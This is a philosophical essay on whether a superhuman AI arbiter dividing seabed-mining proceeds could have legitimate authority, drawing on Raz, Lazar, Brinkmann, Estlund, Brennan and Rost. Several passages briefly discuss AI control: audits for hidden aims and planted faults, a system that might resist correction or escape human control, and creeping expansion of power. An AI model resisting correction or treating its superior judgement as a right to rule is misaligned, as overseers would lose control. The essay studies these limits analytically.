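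The normal justification thesis describes the usual way to show that one person has authority over another. The subject must be likely to better follow the reasons that already apply to her by treating the other person's directives as binding than by working from those reasons herself. Under the independence condition, it must also matter more in the case at hand to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants a well-run club and doesn't care about slides loses nothing by leaving the question to the board. Marriage is different, because people have reason to choose their own partners even if a matchmaker would choose better.

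Raz also says an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons its subjects already have. The directive then replaces those reasons, so a club member who accepts the ban does not weigh it against her children's enjoyment every time they visit the marina.

The normal justification thesis sets a comparative standard. If a country's own negotiators would judge a question correctly 60% of the time, the arbiter only has to do better than that. Its authority can also vary by subject. The arbiter might have authority over how much sediment a machine may stir up, because it judges this better than any government, but not over how to share the money.

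Raz added in 2006 that subjects must be able to know who meets these conditions. His argument for this knowability condition runs roughly as follows:

1. The point of an authority is to help its subjects act on reasons they already have.
2. Subjects can reliably get this help only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what it directs.
3. They can have such beliefs only if they are able to find out who meets the conditions for authority.
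4. So nobody has authority over people who are unable to find out that they have it.

Suppose two AI systems propose different formulas for dividing the seabed, and only one is wise. A government that cannot tell them apart could toss a coin and follow the wise one half the time, but its success would then depend on the coin, and the wise system would have given the government no reliable help. How thoroughly people must be able to investigate an authority depends on how much they stand to gain from a good one. For a permanent division of the seabed, that could mean years of tests.

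Subjects must also be able to tell what the ruling is. Raz imagines parties to a dispute who are told only that the arbitrator has made the correct decision, which doesn't help them. Leiter Reports' *Authorities that Perform a “Partial Service”* (2007) quotes the principle he draws from this, that people must be able to identify a directive without relying on the considerations it is supposed to settle. The seabed formula easily meets this requirement because anyone can look up each country's share, but an instruction to divide the proceeds fairly would not.

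### Whether Raz needs the condition

Kirby finds a gap in the argument as Raz states it. People can reliably do what reason requires without any belief about authority, for instance because they fear punishment. A mining company that stayed out of closed sites only to avoid a fine would protect the sponges as well as one that respected the arbiter. Kirby therefore suggests that Raz must see authority as something that helps people judge for themselves how to act well. A person who obeys an authority because she has good reason to trust it still relies on her own judgement, as she does when she takes advice.

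Other parts of Raz's work seem to reject the condition. He defends governments that act on true beliefs about what makes a life good, even when some citizens' false beliefs prevent them from recognising the government's authority. He wrote in 1998 that Nazis and religious extremists "are the people we need a government to control".

Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose whether to keep the condition. If he keeps it, people can obey an authority and remain self-reliant, but a government has no authority over citizens who sincerely reject the values it acts on. If he drops it, the government keeps its authority over those citizens, but they may have a duty to act against their own best judgement.

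A compromise would be to require only that people of normal capacities could come to recognise the authority. Kirby objects that "normal" is ambiguous. If it means average, the authority depends on the opinions of a majority that may be mistaken. If it means able to recognise a true authority, every true authority meets the condition, so the condition adds nothing.

Kirby is equally unimpressed by the idea that people who disagree could recognise the authority "in principle". Suppose Robert Nozick's libertarian theory is true, and John Rawls, his best-known opponent, studies it carefully and remains unconvinced. Rawls would have agreed if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby points out that his own dog would also agree if it were a libertarian philosopher.

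Raz could also separate authority from coercion. A government would then have authority only over people who recognise it, but it could still force others to do what morality already requires, as private individuals sometimes may. It could not punish them for breaking its laws, because those laws never bound them. In the seabed case, states that trusted the arbiter might be entitled to stop a neighbour from wrecking a site, but only because of the damage, not because the neighbour had disobeyed the arbiter.

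If Raz dropped the condition altogether, an arbiter that nobody could recognise might have authority over everyone. But his examples involve citizens who miss something other people can see, and it is much easier to accept that such citizens are bound.

### Whether subjects could meet it

Placani gives three reasons to doubt that subjects can know who has authority on Raz's terms. Placani first argues that the normal justification thesis supports only accepting that someone has authority, not believing it. To accept a claim is to act on the assumption that it is true, as scientists do when they build on a theory they don't believe. A delegate who thinks her country will do better by treating the arbiter's rulings as binding has a reason to act as if the arbiter had authority, but this doesn't show that it has authority.

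Raz could reply that, leaving aside some further moral considerations, this is what having authority consists in, so there is nothing more for the delegate to believe. The reply is fairly strong, but if she is uncertain how good the arbiter is, she can still have good reason to follow it without knowing that it has authority. In the earlier example, the system was equally likely to have a 90% or a 50% chance of being right about the seabed, which averages to 70%. If her own negotiators have a 60% chance, she should follow the system, even though the probability that it is a better judge than they are is only one half.

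The second problem concerns the independence condition. Raz concedes that it may be impossible to compare the value of acting on the right reasons with the value of deciding for oneself, and that nothing then determines whether a person is subject to authority. An island state might want a good rule for the seabed next to its waters and also want to make that rule itself. If nothing determines which is more important, further evidence of the arbiter's wisdom won't settle whether the arbiter has authority over the state.

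Finally, Placani complains that Raz never fully explains "right reason", the standard subjects are supposed to use to judge whether an authority helps them. Countries with different traditions will judge this differently. A subject who accepts a directive must also set aside the reasons it replaces, although she may need them to check whether the directive serves her well. A yacht club member could at least ask the board to go through its reasons with her, but a delegate who can't follow the reasons for the formula would have to wait for its results.

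None of this shows that the condition is false. If subjects can rarely meet it, Raz may have to accept that there is less legitimate authority than most people think. Someone confident that ordinary governments have authority over their citizens will instead see this as a reason to weaken the condition.

### Power that people cannot examine

Lazar reaches a similar condition from a concern with equality. He understands power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes, and he thinks it threatens the equal standing of those subject to it. His argument can be put like this:

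1. Power over others is normally permissible only if those who hold it observe proper limits and procedures, and the political community has authorised them.
2. They can satisfy these requirements only if members of the community are able to tell that they do.
3. So power that the community cannot assess in this way is normally impermissible.

He says "normally" because a goal can sometimes be important enough to justify power that fails these requirements. He defends the second premise by asking what would happen if officials did everything else right but in secret.

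Accountability would fail, because people can't challenge or replace officials for breaking rules if they can't find out that it happened. Equal standing would fail too. Lazar thinks that a relationship depends partly on how the people in it understand it, so citizens who can't tell whether officials treat them as equals don't have an equal relationship with those officials. This seems too strong as a claim about treatment. A nurse who sees patients in order of urgency treats them equally even if none of them knows how ill the others are. It is more plausible as a claim about standing, since a patient who has waited six hours without knowing why is at the nurse's mercy.

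Authorisation would also fail. Lazar compares it to consent, which is of doubtful value when it is uninformed. Other people need to be able to learn of it too. If a man lends someone his car while he is abroad, his neighbour has reason to stop the borrower from driving away unless the owner has told her about the loan or the borrower can show her the keys. And people can't withdraw an authorisation unless they can find out whether it is still in force.

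Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 1,000 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells a passer-by to pick up some litter that she did not drop. If he could show that he was a constable, his order would give her a reason to do it. Since he can't, Lazar concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed.

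This is a good argument for requiring a public appointment, but the states could meet that requirement by voting openly to appoint the system and publishing its mandate. They still could not verify its wisdom, and the constables did not need any special wisdom. A bigger difficulty is that if the formula is permanent, the states cannot withdraw their authorisation when they have second thoughts. An arbiter with a ten-year mandate would come closer to Lazar's standard.

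Another of Lazar's examples does bear on wisdom. A man bases all his decisions on his horoscope, and by luck his life goes very well. A second man makes the same choices because he understands why they are right. Lazar thinks the first man is less self-determining, and that a community likewise becomes less self-determining if it deliberately relies on a system it can't understand.

The comparison is persuasive partly because the first man has no good reason to trust his astrologer. If she had been right about 300 earlier decisions, following her would be more like following a doctor. But he still would not know why he was living as he did, and he could not consider whether he agreed with her reasons. A country that adopted the formula because of the system's excellent record would be in much the same position.

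Rawls and the philosopher Thomas Christiano also want people to be able to see that their institutions are just or legitimate. Rawls asked how people with deeply different values could live together in a stable society. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, interprets Rawls's answer as requiring common knowledge of the reasons that support the basic institutions. On this reading, everyone must know that these reasons are acceptable to all, know that everyone else knows it, and so on. If an expert privately convinced each of the 172 delegations that the arbiter was sound, each might still wonder whether the others were convinced and would keep to the formula. A public hearing could remove that doubt.

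Christiano says just institutions must be "able to display the fact of their justice to ordinary persons". He bases legitimate authority on public equality, which requires that people can see they are treated as equals. If a landlocked country receives a tenth of what it expected and nobody can explain the reason to it, it cannot see that it is being treated as an equal, even if it is.

### Legitimacy that people cannot see

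Brinkmann argues that legitimacy can be beyond ordinary people's knowledge, but he takes the opposite view seriously. He begins with the example of Anthony, whose government conscripts him to fight in a just war. Top politicians and diplomats keep secret the only reasons that make it just, so Anthony finds no justification however hard he looks. It seems wrong, or at least troubling, to make him fight. Brinkmann still thinks that a good theory of legitimacy will sometimes leave people knowing as little as Anthony does.

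He calls a value transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly come to know whether something has it. This differs from David Estlund's requirement that power be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, since a government might know that a formula maximises total income and still deny that total income is what matters. Brinkmann has a direct argument that legitimacy is not transparent:

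1. If an exercise of power is extremely unjust, it is illegitimate.
2. Ordinary people are sometimes unable to know that an exercise of power is extremely unjust.
3. So they are sometimes unable to know that it is illegitimate.

To show how injustice can be hidden, he describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college. Smith's tutors criticise him more harshly than they criticise his classmates and help him less, and the other students denigrate him. He drops out, and everyone, including Smith, concludes that he lacked the talent. The dean sees only demanding teachers and some banter. Smith has suffered an injustice, but many of those involved, perhaps even Smith, are in no position to know it.

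A simpler theory of justice would not make injustice easy to see. Suppose people justly own whatever they were first to claim or have acquired by voluntary exchange. Knowing whether a farmer justly owns a field would then require tracing every sale back to the original claim. Brinkmann also denies that the worst injustices are always obvious. Almost all past societies had slavery, colonial exploitation, rigid class hierarchy or other serious wrongs, and he holds that some ordinary members of these societies were not in a position to know that their society was unjust.

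He also gives an indirect argument. People use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the arrangements they live under, but those arrangements partly determine what they can know. If power could be illegitimate only when ordinary people could recognise it as such, nobody could correctly call a society illegitimate if it had taught its members to approve of their own oppression.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter objects that legitimacy is supposed to settle what people should do, which it can't do if they can't recognise it. Brinkmann replies that "settle" is ambiguous and that the argument is doubtful on most readings. If it means ending all debate, for example, legitimacy doesn't do that even when everyone recognises it. He adds that a concept can have several functions. University grades record merit but also motivate students, so anonymous marking may suit one purpose without always being best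 overall. Even if legitimacy mainly serves to settle disputes, people also need it for criticism, which sometimes requires that legitimacy be hard to recognise.

Another argument for transparency is that governments can be effective only if people give moral support to the same institutions, which they can do only if they can see for themselves that those institutions deserve it. Brinkmann doubts that governments need this support, since many function through habit, self-interest and fear. The seabed formula might function through self-interest too, because mining companies want secure claims whatever they think of the arbiter. If effectiveness means a deeper stability based on everyone's moral support, Brinkmann doubts that it should always take priority. He imagines a feminist government that accepts some instability because it cannot otherwise abolish patriarchy.

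These are good reasons to reject transparency as Brinkmann defines it, but that definition is very demanding because it requires that people be able to recognise illegitimate power as well as legitimate power. Raz could accept that some illegitimate authorities escape notice, because he claims only that legitimate ones must be recognisable. The need for criticism also concerns illegitimacy that people fail to see, whereas defenders of the arbiter need a right to rule that people fail to see.

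Hidden injustice still causes some trouble for Raz. If an unjust college can look exactly like a just one to the people inside it, people at a just college may not know that it is just.

Brinkmann offers an example of legitimacy that some people can't see. He thinks a government that was dismantling patriarchy could have a right to obedience from sexists who couldn't recognise that right. But the government's supporters could recognise it, as the politicians in Anthony's country know that the war is just. Peter requires only that at least one citizen have access to the grounds of legitimacy, and Brinkmann accepts that this is compatible with his view. An arbiter whose wisdom nobody could establish might fail even Peter's requirement.

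### Each ruling or the whole system

If legitimacy requires people to understand each ruling, the seabed arbiter lacks it, because nobody can follow the reasons for its formula. Raz can't require this, since people who had to check every directive themselves would have little use for an authority. Lazar doesn't require it either. He thinks a government can show that it uses power properly by explaining either its individual decisions or the system that produces them, depending on the stakes and what is feasible.

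In Australia, an automated system known as Robodebt sent thousands of notices demanding that people repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system had improperly averaged people's incomes. The public could object to the whole scheme on that basis without needing an explanation of each notice.

Critics point out that human decisions are obscure too, because people often invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar replies that citizens don't need to see into an official's mind. An institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and who authorised the decision. The states could require much the same of the arbiter. They could publish the surveys it used and trace its mandate to a vote. They could also use consistency tests to look for favouritism, and check whether a 1% change in the nickel price makes any country's share collapse.

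But Lazar also wants explanations to show that a system decides for the right reasons and to reveal the value judgements built into it. Inspection might show which considerations the arbiter used, but not whether it gave them the proper weight.

Assessing the system instead of each ruling works best when the system makes many similar decisions, such as granting mining licences. For a single permanent division, knowing that the system is reliable may be almost as hard as knowing that the formula is right.

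### Everyone, or everyone competent

If legitimacy required that every person be able to recognise it, no arbiter or government could be legitimate. Lazar therefore asks for explanations that would satisfy a reasonably competent citizen. He thinks democratic citizenship requires some understanding from citizens, so the powerful need not tailor explanations to each person's abilities.

Brinkmann objects that such a restricted audience is hard to define fairly, and Kirby finds the same difficulty in Raz's "normal capacities". The system's makers could say that any competent delegate can see how good it is, and dismiss those who disagree as incompetent. To prevent this, the states would have to fix the standard of competence in advance. For example, they could choose 100 citizens by lottery, give them six months and help from specialists, and ask them to tell sound systems from faulty ones in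 a set where researchers know which are which. If most succeeded, that would be good evidence that competent people can recognise a sound system of that kind. Researchers could build such a set for sediment limits, but they don't know which systems weigh incomes against species correctly.

More time would help only up to a point. Brinkmann says he could perhaps understand quantum mechanics after serious study, but knowledge so far out of reach can't guide what people do now or lead them to support an institution.

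He also considers a rule that as many people as possible should be able to tell what legitimacy requires, and objects that it would favour very simple theories over better ones. By a similar rule, the states should give every country an equal share of the proceeds. Anyone could check that they had done so, but a country of a billion people would get only as much as one of 40,000.

### Auditors on the public's behalf

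A less demanding version of the condition allows a few people to check on behalf of everyone else. Lazar accepts this when publicity would defeat the purpose. For example, an army can explain its AI-assisted decisions to the public's representatives in a secure setting, so that the enemy doesn't hear the explanation. Raz seems to allow something similar, since Kirby quotes him as saying that people who can't fully understand a justification may rely partly on testimony.

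Representatives are a good solution to secrecy because they can learn what the generals know. They help less when even those with access can't understand the reasoning. Auditors of the seabed system could read files that the public never sees, but they would still have to judge the system by its record, its internal representations, its performance in debates and indirect checks.

Citizens who rely on auditors face the novice-expert problem again, because they can't assess an audit by its content. The problem is easier at this level, though, because auditors are human specialists whose work other specialists can follow and criticise. Their mistakes are also easier to count. Suppose researchers plant faults in 20 of 50 AI systems. One team of auditors finds 17 of the faulty systems and wrongly flags two sound ones, while another finds eight and wrongly flags 12. Someone who knows nothing about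 AI can see which team is better, as long as she trusts the people who ran the test.

The auditors' interests can also work in the public's favour. The mining countries, the landlocked countries and the countries that oppose mining could each appoint a team. If the formula favoured the mining countries, the other two teams would have good reason to expose it, so their approval would carry more weight than approval from three teams hired by the system's makers. This would also reduce the problem Levy raised, that people start out trusting different institutions. But all three teams might use the same methods and miss the same fault.

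Even perfect auditors cannot give citizens more confidence than the available checks support. Suppose a favourable report justifies 80% confidence that the arbiter is sound if the auditors are honest and capable, but leaves a citizen at 50% if they are not. A citizen who reads the report and is 90% sure that the auditors are honest and capable should be 77% confident in the arbiter. If she were certain of this, her confidence would rise only to 80%. To raise it further, the auditors would need better ways of checking the arbiter.

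When the arbiter sets sediment limits, auditors can compare its forecasts with what happens after the machines have passed. Citizens could learn from the auditors that the arbiter sets these limits better than their own governments do. An arbiter with only this task could meet Raz's condition, and probably Lazar's, provided that the states could replace the auditors and withdraw the arbiter's mandate.

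Nobody has comparable evidence about how to weigh incomes against species. Auditors could report that the arbiter is consistent, seems sincere and has been right about many other things. Their report might give a country good reason to take the arbiter's advice on dividing the seabed, but the country still wouldn't know that the arbiter had authority to decide. If Brinkmann is right, the arbiter might have that authority anyway. But if a reluctant country asked why the formula should bind it, the other states could offer no more proof of the arbiter's authority than the litter constable could offer the passer-by of his own.

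## From trustworthy judgement to the right to decide

Suppose the checks succeed. Three rival teams of auditors find no hidden aim in the seabed system, its ten-year forecasts come true, and every delegation has good reason to think the system's formula is better than any the states could negotiate. One landlocked country agrees that the system judges better than its own ministers but still refuses to sign. The other states are justified in trusting the system, but they still need to know whether this entitles them, or the system, to impose the formula.

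### Trust without legitimacy, and the reverse

Warranted trust and the right to decide are separate, and an arbiter can have both, either or neither. An arbitrator with an excellent record, whom two companies have agreed in writing to obey, has both. A nutritionist may know exactly what a man should eat, and he may have every reason to believe her, but she has no right to control what he eats. A newly elected fisheries minister who knows little about fish has the right to set the quota, although nobody in the fishing ports trusts his judgement. A general who seizes a country and bases his decisions on horoscopes has neither trust nor legitimacy. The refusing country sees the seabed system much as the man sees his nutritionist, as a source of advice that may deserve trust but has no right to decide for it.

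The minister is the most controversial of these examples. On Raz's account, he would lack authority over fishermen who would do better by following their own judgement. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) defends the more common view with the example of a jury. After a properly run trial, neighbours who are sure that an acquitted man is guilty may not punish him themselves, and a jailer may not free a convicted prisoner he believes innocent. Within limits, these duties hold even when the jury is wrong.

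Estlund thinks a jury's verdict binds people partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, so it would not bind them if the jury drew lots. He says the same of democracy. Few people would think a coin toss between two policies justified a law as well as a vote does. Yet the coin toss is perfectly fair, since everyone has the same lack of influence over the result. On this view, a decision procedure must be better than chance, but it need not be the most accurate one available. An assembly of ordinary delegates could therefore have the right to divide the seabed even if a wiser system does not.

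### Estlund's case against rule by the wise

Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". The usual argument for it is that some answers to political questions are better than others, that some people know more of the better answers, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund accepts the first two claims but denies that the third follows. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the surgeon's skill. Rost notes that Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* also rejects the inference without doubting that experts exist.

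So far, this shows only that the case for epistocracy has a gap. Estlund also argues that superior wisdom can't fill it:

1. Nobody may rule others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
2. Whoever the wise are, some qualified points of view would deny that they are wise enough to rule.
3. So even people who really are wiser may not rule on that ground.

"Qualified" means roughly "reasonable". It excludes the crazy and the vicious, so a man who rejects a law because he wants his own race to dominate can't block it. But it includes many people who are mistaken. Estlund supports the first premise with the example of religion. If one religion is true and has implications for politics, anyone who thinks the wise should rule must accept rule by that religion's followers, even if she sincerely doubts their beliefs. Most people would refuse, and they would not think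 their refusal depended on the religion being false.

The second premise has less support. Estlund says in *Why Not Epistocracy?* that he assumes it, though he defends it in one difficult case. John Stuart Mill wanted to give everyone a vote and educated people more than one. It is hard to deny that education helps people govern well, but educated people might share some other trait that cancels the benefit. If most of them are rich men, the state could give the extra votes to a more representative sample of educated people. A critic might then suspect that this sample contains more racists than average, which nobody could measure, or has some harmful trait nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks such suspicions are often reasonable, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past. If so, the extra votes fail the test even if the suspicions are false.

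The refusing country could raise the same suspicion about the seabed system, because training it to judge well may also have given it some trait that no auditor knows to look for. Estlund does not count every irrefutable doubt as reasonable, though. He mentions crazy beliefs about ghosts and conspiracies but gives no general rule for telling them apart from legitimate suspicions. A country would have a better claim to be reasonable if it could describe a test that would satisfy it than if it would reject any system on any evidence.

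### Agreeing on who is reasonable

The first premise raises a difficulty because it must pass its own test. Lister (2010) points out in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that every qualified point of view would have to accept exactly the same list of qualified views. Suppose positions on seabed mining run from 0 (no mining) to 100 (mining everywhere), and those from 20 to 80 are qualified. A country at 80 must then consider a country at 20 reasonable and a country at 81 unreasonable, even though it agrees with the country at 81 about almost everything.

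Estlund answers that a view must accept the correct list to count as qualified. Lister finds this too easy, because qualified views would then agree about the list by definition.

Lister also asks what should happen when no proposal passes the test. In the seabed case, that default could settle the whole dispute. If the default is no mining, countries that oppose mining can get their way by rejecting every formula. If the default is that anyone may mine, the countries with the best ships will take most of the nodules. Reasonable people disagree about the default as well, so the states would still be imposing something on someone if they turned the system down.

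These are good reasons not to treat the acceptability requirement as a simple veto. But they do not affect Estlund's point that knowing the right answer is different from having the right to enforce it, because that point does not depend on which views count as reasonable.

### If the evidence became overwhelming

What people can reasonably doubt depends on the evidence. Brennan says in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that no reasonable person could object to an exam deciding who may vote if there were "indisputable evidence" that it separated competent voters from incompetent ones. Aristotle thought that a group usually judges better than its wisest member alone, since the others have something to add. But he also thought that if one person were so much wiser that consulting the rest would gain nothing, that person should rule, and any claim by the rest to rule over him would be ridiculous.

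The evidence that the system judges well could become overwhelming on some subjects. If it had been right about sediment 3,000 times, a country would be unreasonable to call it a poor judge of sediment. But the states have no such record for the choice between incomes and species. In the earlier example, three passed checks and a clean audit left a state 93% confident that the arbiter was wise. When the ruling is permanent, a country could hesitate over the remaining 7% reasonably and in good faith.

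Even a country with no doubts about the arbiter's wisdom could deny that wisdom gives anyone the right to command it. Brennan illustrates Estlund's view by saying that nobody may force him to listen to a Celine Dion album, even with indisputable proof that he would love it. The comparison is limited because the album affects only the listener. A country that tears up a closed site damages something that belongs to everyone, so it can't say that the choice is its own business.

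Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, asks how far the right not to be ruled by others extends. He points out that citizens of a democracy are still subject to one another's power, and equally so, because each must obey laws that the others vote for. He calls this symmetrical subjection. An arbiter that made rules for the states without being bound by those rules would have more one-sided power, like that of officials of a colonising state who vote on a colony's laws.

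People accept one-sided power over children. Estlund explains this by a competence gap, in which the child falls below some threshold of competence and the adult who steps in would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. Preventing mistakes isn't enough by itself. A chess champion may not take over a good player's game just because she would play it better. If the same limit applies to political power, whether governments fall below the threshold matters more than how wise the arbiter is. Governments have talked for more than a decade without agreeing on mining rules, possibly because they are incompetent, but possibly because each understands its own interests well.

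Estlund leaves open whether a large enough gap would justify epistocracy. He observes that every defence of democracy he considers, including his own, has to explain why equality, or agreement among reasonable people, should matter more than much better and more just decisions. Someone who held that it always does would have to accept any disaster that only an unequal form of rule could prevent. Estlund doesn't claim that defenders of democracy can't meet this challenge.

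His objection to rule by the wise therefore weakens as the evidence and the stakes increase. The refusing country's claim to equal power would carry little weight if everyone could see that the ocean would die without the system's rules, but it is much harder to dismiss if the formula is merely fairer than the compromise the states would have reached.

### A right to competent rule

Brennan thinks defenders of democracy have overlooked an injustice in their own system. He describes a jury that ignores the evidence, another that decides by conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. In his view, the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict and the government may not enforce it, even if the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor spells out in alphabet soup wrongs the patient, even if the drug works.

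Brennan concludes that nobody may impose momentous decisions by force unless competent and reasonable people make them in a competent and reasonable way. He applies this to voters and proposes using an exam to exclude the least competent. He says this avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not rule, not that experts should.

The principle could count against the delegates. If no human body can competently judge how to divide the seabed permanently, none may impose such a division. The system would not gain the right to impose one by default, since Brennan leaves open whether anyone should be boss at all. The states could instead make a modest division and renew it every ten years, which they may be competent to judge.

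The principle also applies to each decision separately. If a jury decides one case irrationally, the defendant in that case can object even if the jury decided all its other cases well. So the refusing country may ask whether the system reached this ruling competently, and a record of 300 good rulings is only indirect evidence that it did.

Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that his exam would violate the acceptability requirement, but he considers this a lesser injustice than rule by incompetent voters. He compares the exam to a minimum voting age, which excludes some capable 17-year-olds. People who fail the exam can study and try again, and the 17-year-olds will reach voting age. No one could ever reach the arbiter's level by studying, so this defence does not extend to a system that permanently excludes everyone. Brennan also warns that a party in power might use the exam against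 its opponents, and whoever sets the tests for an arbiter would face a similar temptation.

### Whether good results are enough

Some philosophers think all these arguments give procedures too much importance. According to Richard Arneson, nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, since a vote is power over other people. He holds that political arrangements should be judged solely by their results, a view called instrumentalism. If the formula would do more good than any alternative, even after counting the trouble caused by imposing it, an instrumentalist would have no further objection. IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, contrasts this view with pluralism, which requires some combination of just procedures and good outcomes, and notes that pure instrumentalism lends itself to epistocracy.

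Instrumentalism explains why nobody would defend a fair procedure that regularly led to famine. However, even an instrumentalist need not always hand power to the best judge. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) argues that Estlund's objection does not block every form of epistocracy, but he adds his own reason for caution, which is that the way people decide may affect which options they have. Suppose countries that negotiate a division themselves are willing to patrol it, so that formulas worth up to 100 points become workable. They bargain badly and choose one worth 80. If the system decides, nobody volunteers for patrols, and the best workable formula is worth only 70. The result for the seabed is then worse even though the system chose the best option available to it. With other numbers the system would do better, so this is a reason to look at the facts and not a general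 defence of democracy.

The states would also have to judge the results. Rost calls instrumentalism the strongest case for AI governance but thinks it leads to a regress. Suppose the states judge the system by the number of species on the sea floor. The system then reports that this number is a poor guide to ocean health and offers an index that no biologist understands. If the states keep counting species, they may penalise a good policy, but if they adopt the index, they will be judging the system by a measure it designed. To choose well between the two measures, they would have to evaluate the system's reasoning, which they cannot do.

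The regress is a serious obstacle to knowing that an arbiter is legitimate, but it does not show that the arbiter is illegitimate. An instrumentalist can hold that good results confer a right to rule even if nobody can confirm them. To conclude that the arbiter is illegitimate, Rost needs a further premise, such as Raz's or Lazar's demand that people be able to recognise legitimate power. The regress also starts later than his argument suggests. People can tell without an index whether they are hungry or whether the fish have gone, and an arbiter that got these things wrong could hardly explain it away.

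### Rost's six conditions

Rost looks beyond results and sets six conditions for giving an AI system a role in government. He applies them to a fairly favourable case, in which the system tries to fulfil its mandate, deals with one defined subject, and needs regular reauthorisation from human institutions that can suspend or replace it. A permanent seabed formula would fall outside this case.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding for an arbiter far above human level |
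|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for its authority | Fails, because people can't assess its justifications |
| Accountability | Open reasoning, answers to an overseer, and penalties for failure | Weak, though better technical tools might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, and may depend on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Fails, because it could escape their control |
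| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, though better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government can survive its breakdown | Fails, though several competing systems might help |

Rost's most original claim is that some of these safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. Rost thinks legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to evaluate whoever governs them. If an arbiter's reasoning were far beyond them, all three would weaken at once and might protect people little better than one would alone.

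He does not say this of the other three. Subsidiarity fails because a system that succeeds is given more power. Parliaments that see it manage the seabed well may vote to give it control of fisheries, then shipping, and each vote could be democratic. Resilience fails because everyone depends on one system. Corrigibility is a problem because a system that accepts correction must either want to accept it or be unable to resist. Nobody knows how to guarantee that it will want to, and being unable to resist is hard to reconcile with superhuman ability.

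Rost supports much of this with cases. He uses the European Union's "yellow card" to show that formal limits can be weak. It lets national parliaments object to a proposed EU law on the grounds that member states should handle the matter themselves. Twelve parliaments used it against a draft law in 2012, and the European Commission withdrew the draft. But the Commission said it did so because governments didn't support the law, and it could have gone ahead despite the objections.

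Other parts of the framework rest on assertion. Rost says that failing any one condition is enough to rule out a proposal, yet he admits that existing institutions don't fully meet all six. He gives little reason to hold an arbiter to a stricter standard than a central bank. The claim about joint failure is a plausible conceptual argument, but nobody has tested it. It also fits penalties less well than explanations, because voters who know no economics can still dismiss a government, and states might be able to switch off a system they can't evaluate. They would often switch it off at the wrong time, but the threat would still limit the system's power.

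Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying conditions that assume understanding to a system defined as beyond understanding. He replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the conditions. Central banks do well on accountability, for example, while emergency powers do badly on corrigibility. This shows that the conditions can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that any incomprehensible system could meet them. In his second and better reply, he accepts that the conditions carry democratic commitments and asks whether each failure is the fault of the arbiter or the theory. Philosophers developed their accounts of public justification and non-domination for rulers whose minds were much like those of their subjects, and Rost thinks both accounts need new work before anyone can apply them to such an arbiter.

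### Deferring and paying heed

A country that has no right to command its neighbours still has to decide what to do itself. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference, which says that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever they can, because it would probably be right more often than they are on most topics. A delegate who defers completely replaces her own reasons with the system's opinion. If she wanted to close a quarter of the seabed, she would switch to a third if the system recommended it, and just as readily to a tenth.

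Bostrom's principle concerns what to believe. It does not give anyone the right to make others defer, so a country could follow the system in everything and still think its neighbour is free to refuse.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that deference would weaken people's practical judgement. Following Aristotle, they think this judgement needs practice and is a large part of what people value in themselves. They imagine a critic replying that the victims of bad human decisions would rather have better decisions. Other philosophers have tried to satisfy both sides with what they call epistemic heed. They argue that people should use their own judgement as much as possible while paying careful attention to a superintelligence's advice. People should try to understand its reasoning and the data behind it, compare its conclusion with their own, and take its superiority seriously when the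 two differ.

Delegates can't do all of this in the seabed case, because the reasoning is beyond them. They can only compare conclusions. Suppose the system is right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and a delegate 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The system will be right and the delegate wrong on 36% of questions (0.9 × 0.4), and the reverse will be true on 6% (0.1 × 0.6). When they disagree, the system is therefore six times as likely to be right, and she should follow it unless she has special evidence. Heeding the system then leads to the same decisions as deferring to it.

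Working out her own answer first would still keep her in practice, which matters if the states ever have to replace the system. A sharp disagreement between her answer and the system's can also help her decide where to order an audit.

### Advice that nobody can assess

Delegates who can't assess the system's advice may end up adopting all of it, so limiting the system to an advisory role may not avoid the question of its right to decide. If they adopt 200 recommendations in a row, the voting record alone can't show whether the recommendations were all good or the delegates had no grounds for rejecting any. The states could learn more by having the auditors insert a few seriously flawed recommendations. If the delegates approve those too, their approval is no safeguard, and the system is in effect making the decisions.

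The states could keep more of the decision by asking the system only to describe what five different formulas would do to incomes and species, and leaving the choice to the delegates. The delegates would have to trust its forecasts, which they can partly check against its record, but they would decide for themselves how much a species is worth. The states would then give up any superior wisdom the system has about which goals are worth pursuing. The system would also still have considerable influence if it chose the five formulas, so the delegates and their critics should be able to add their own.

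If the states then adopted a formula by treaty, its authority would come from their agreement, and the system would only have helped draft it. That agreement would not by itself bind a country that refused to sign. Estlund thinks people can be bound without consenting if it would be wrong of them to refuse. His example is a society with no courts in which a group devises a fair system of jury trials. A person who rejected its authority would be acting wrongly, and Estlund argues that she can't escape a duty by wrongly refusing to accept it. But his argument requires that the merits of the arrangement be visible from every qualified point of view. A country might therefore be bound by sediment limits that plainly work, whether or not it signed. The division of the proceeds has no such visible merits, so the case for binding a country to it without its consent is much weaker.

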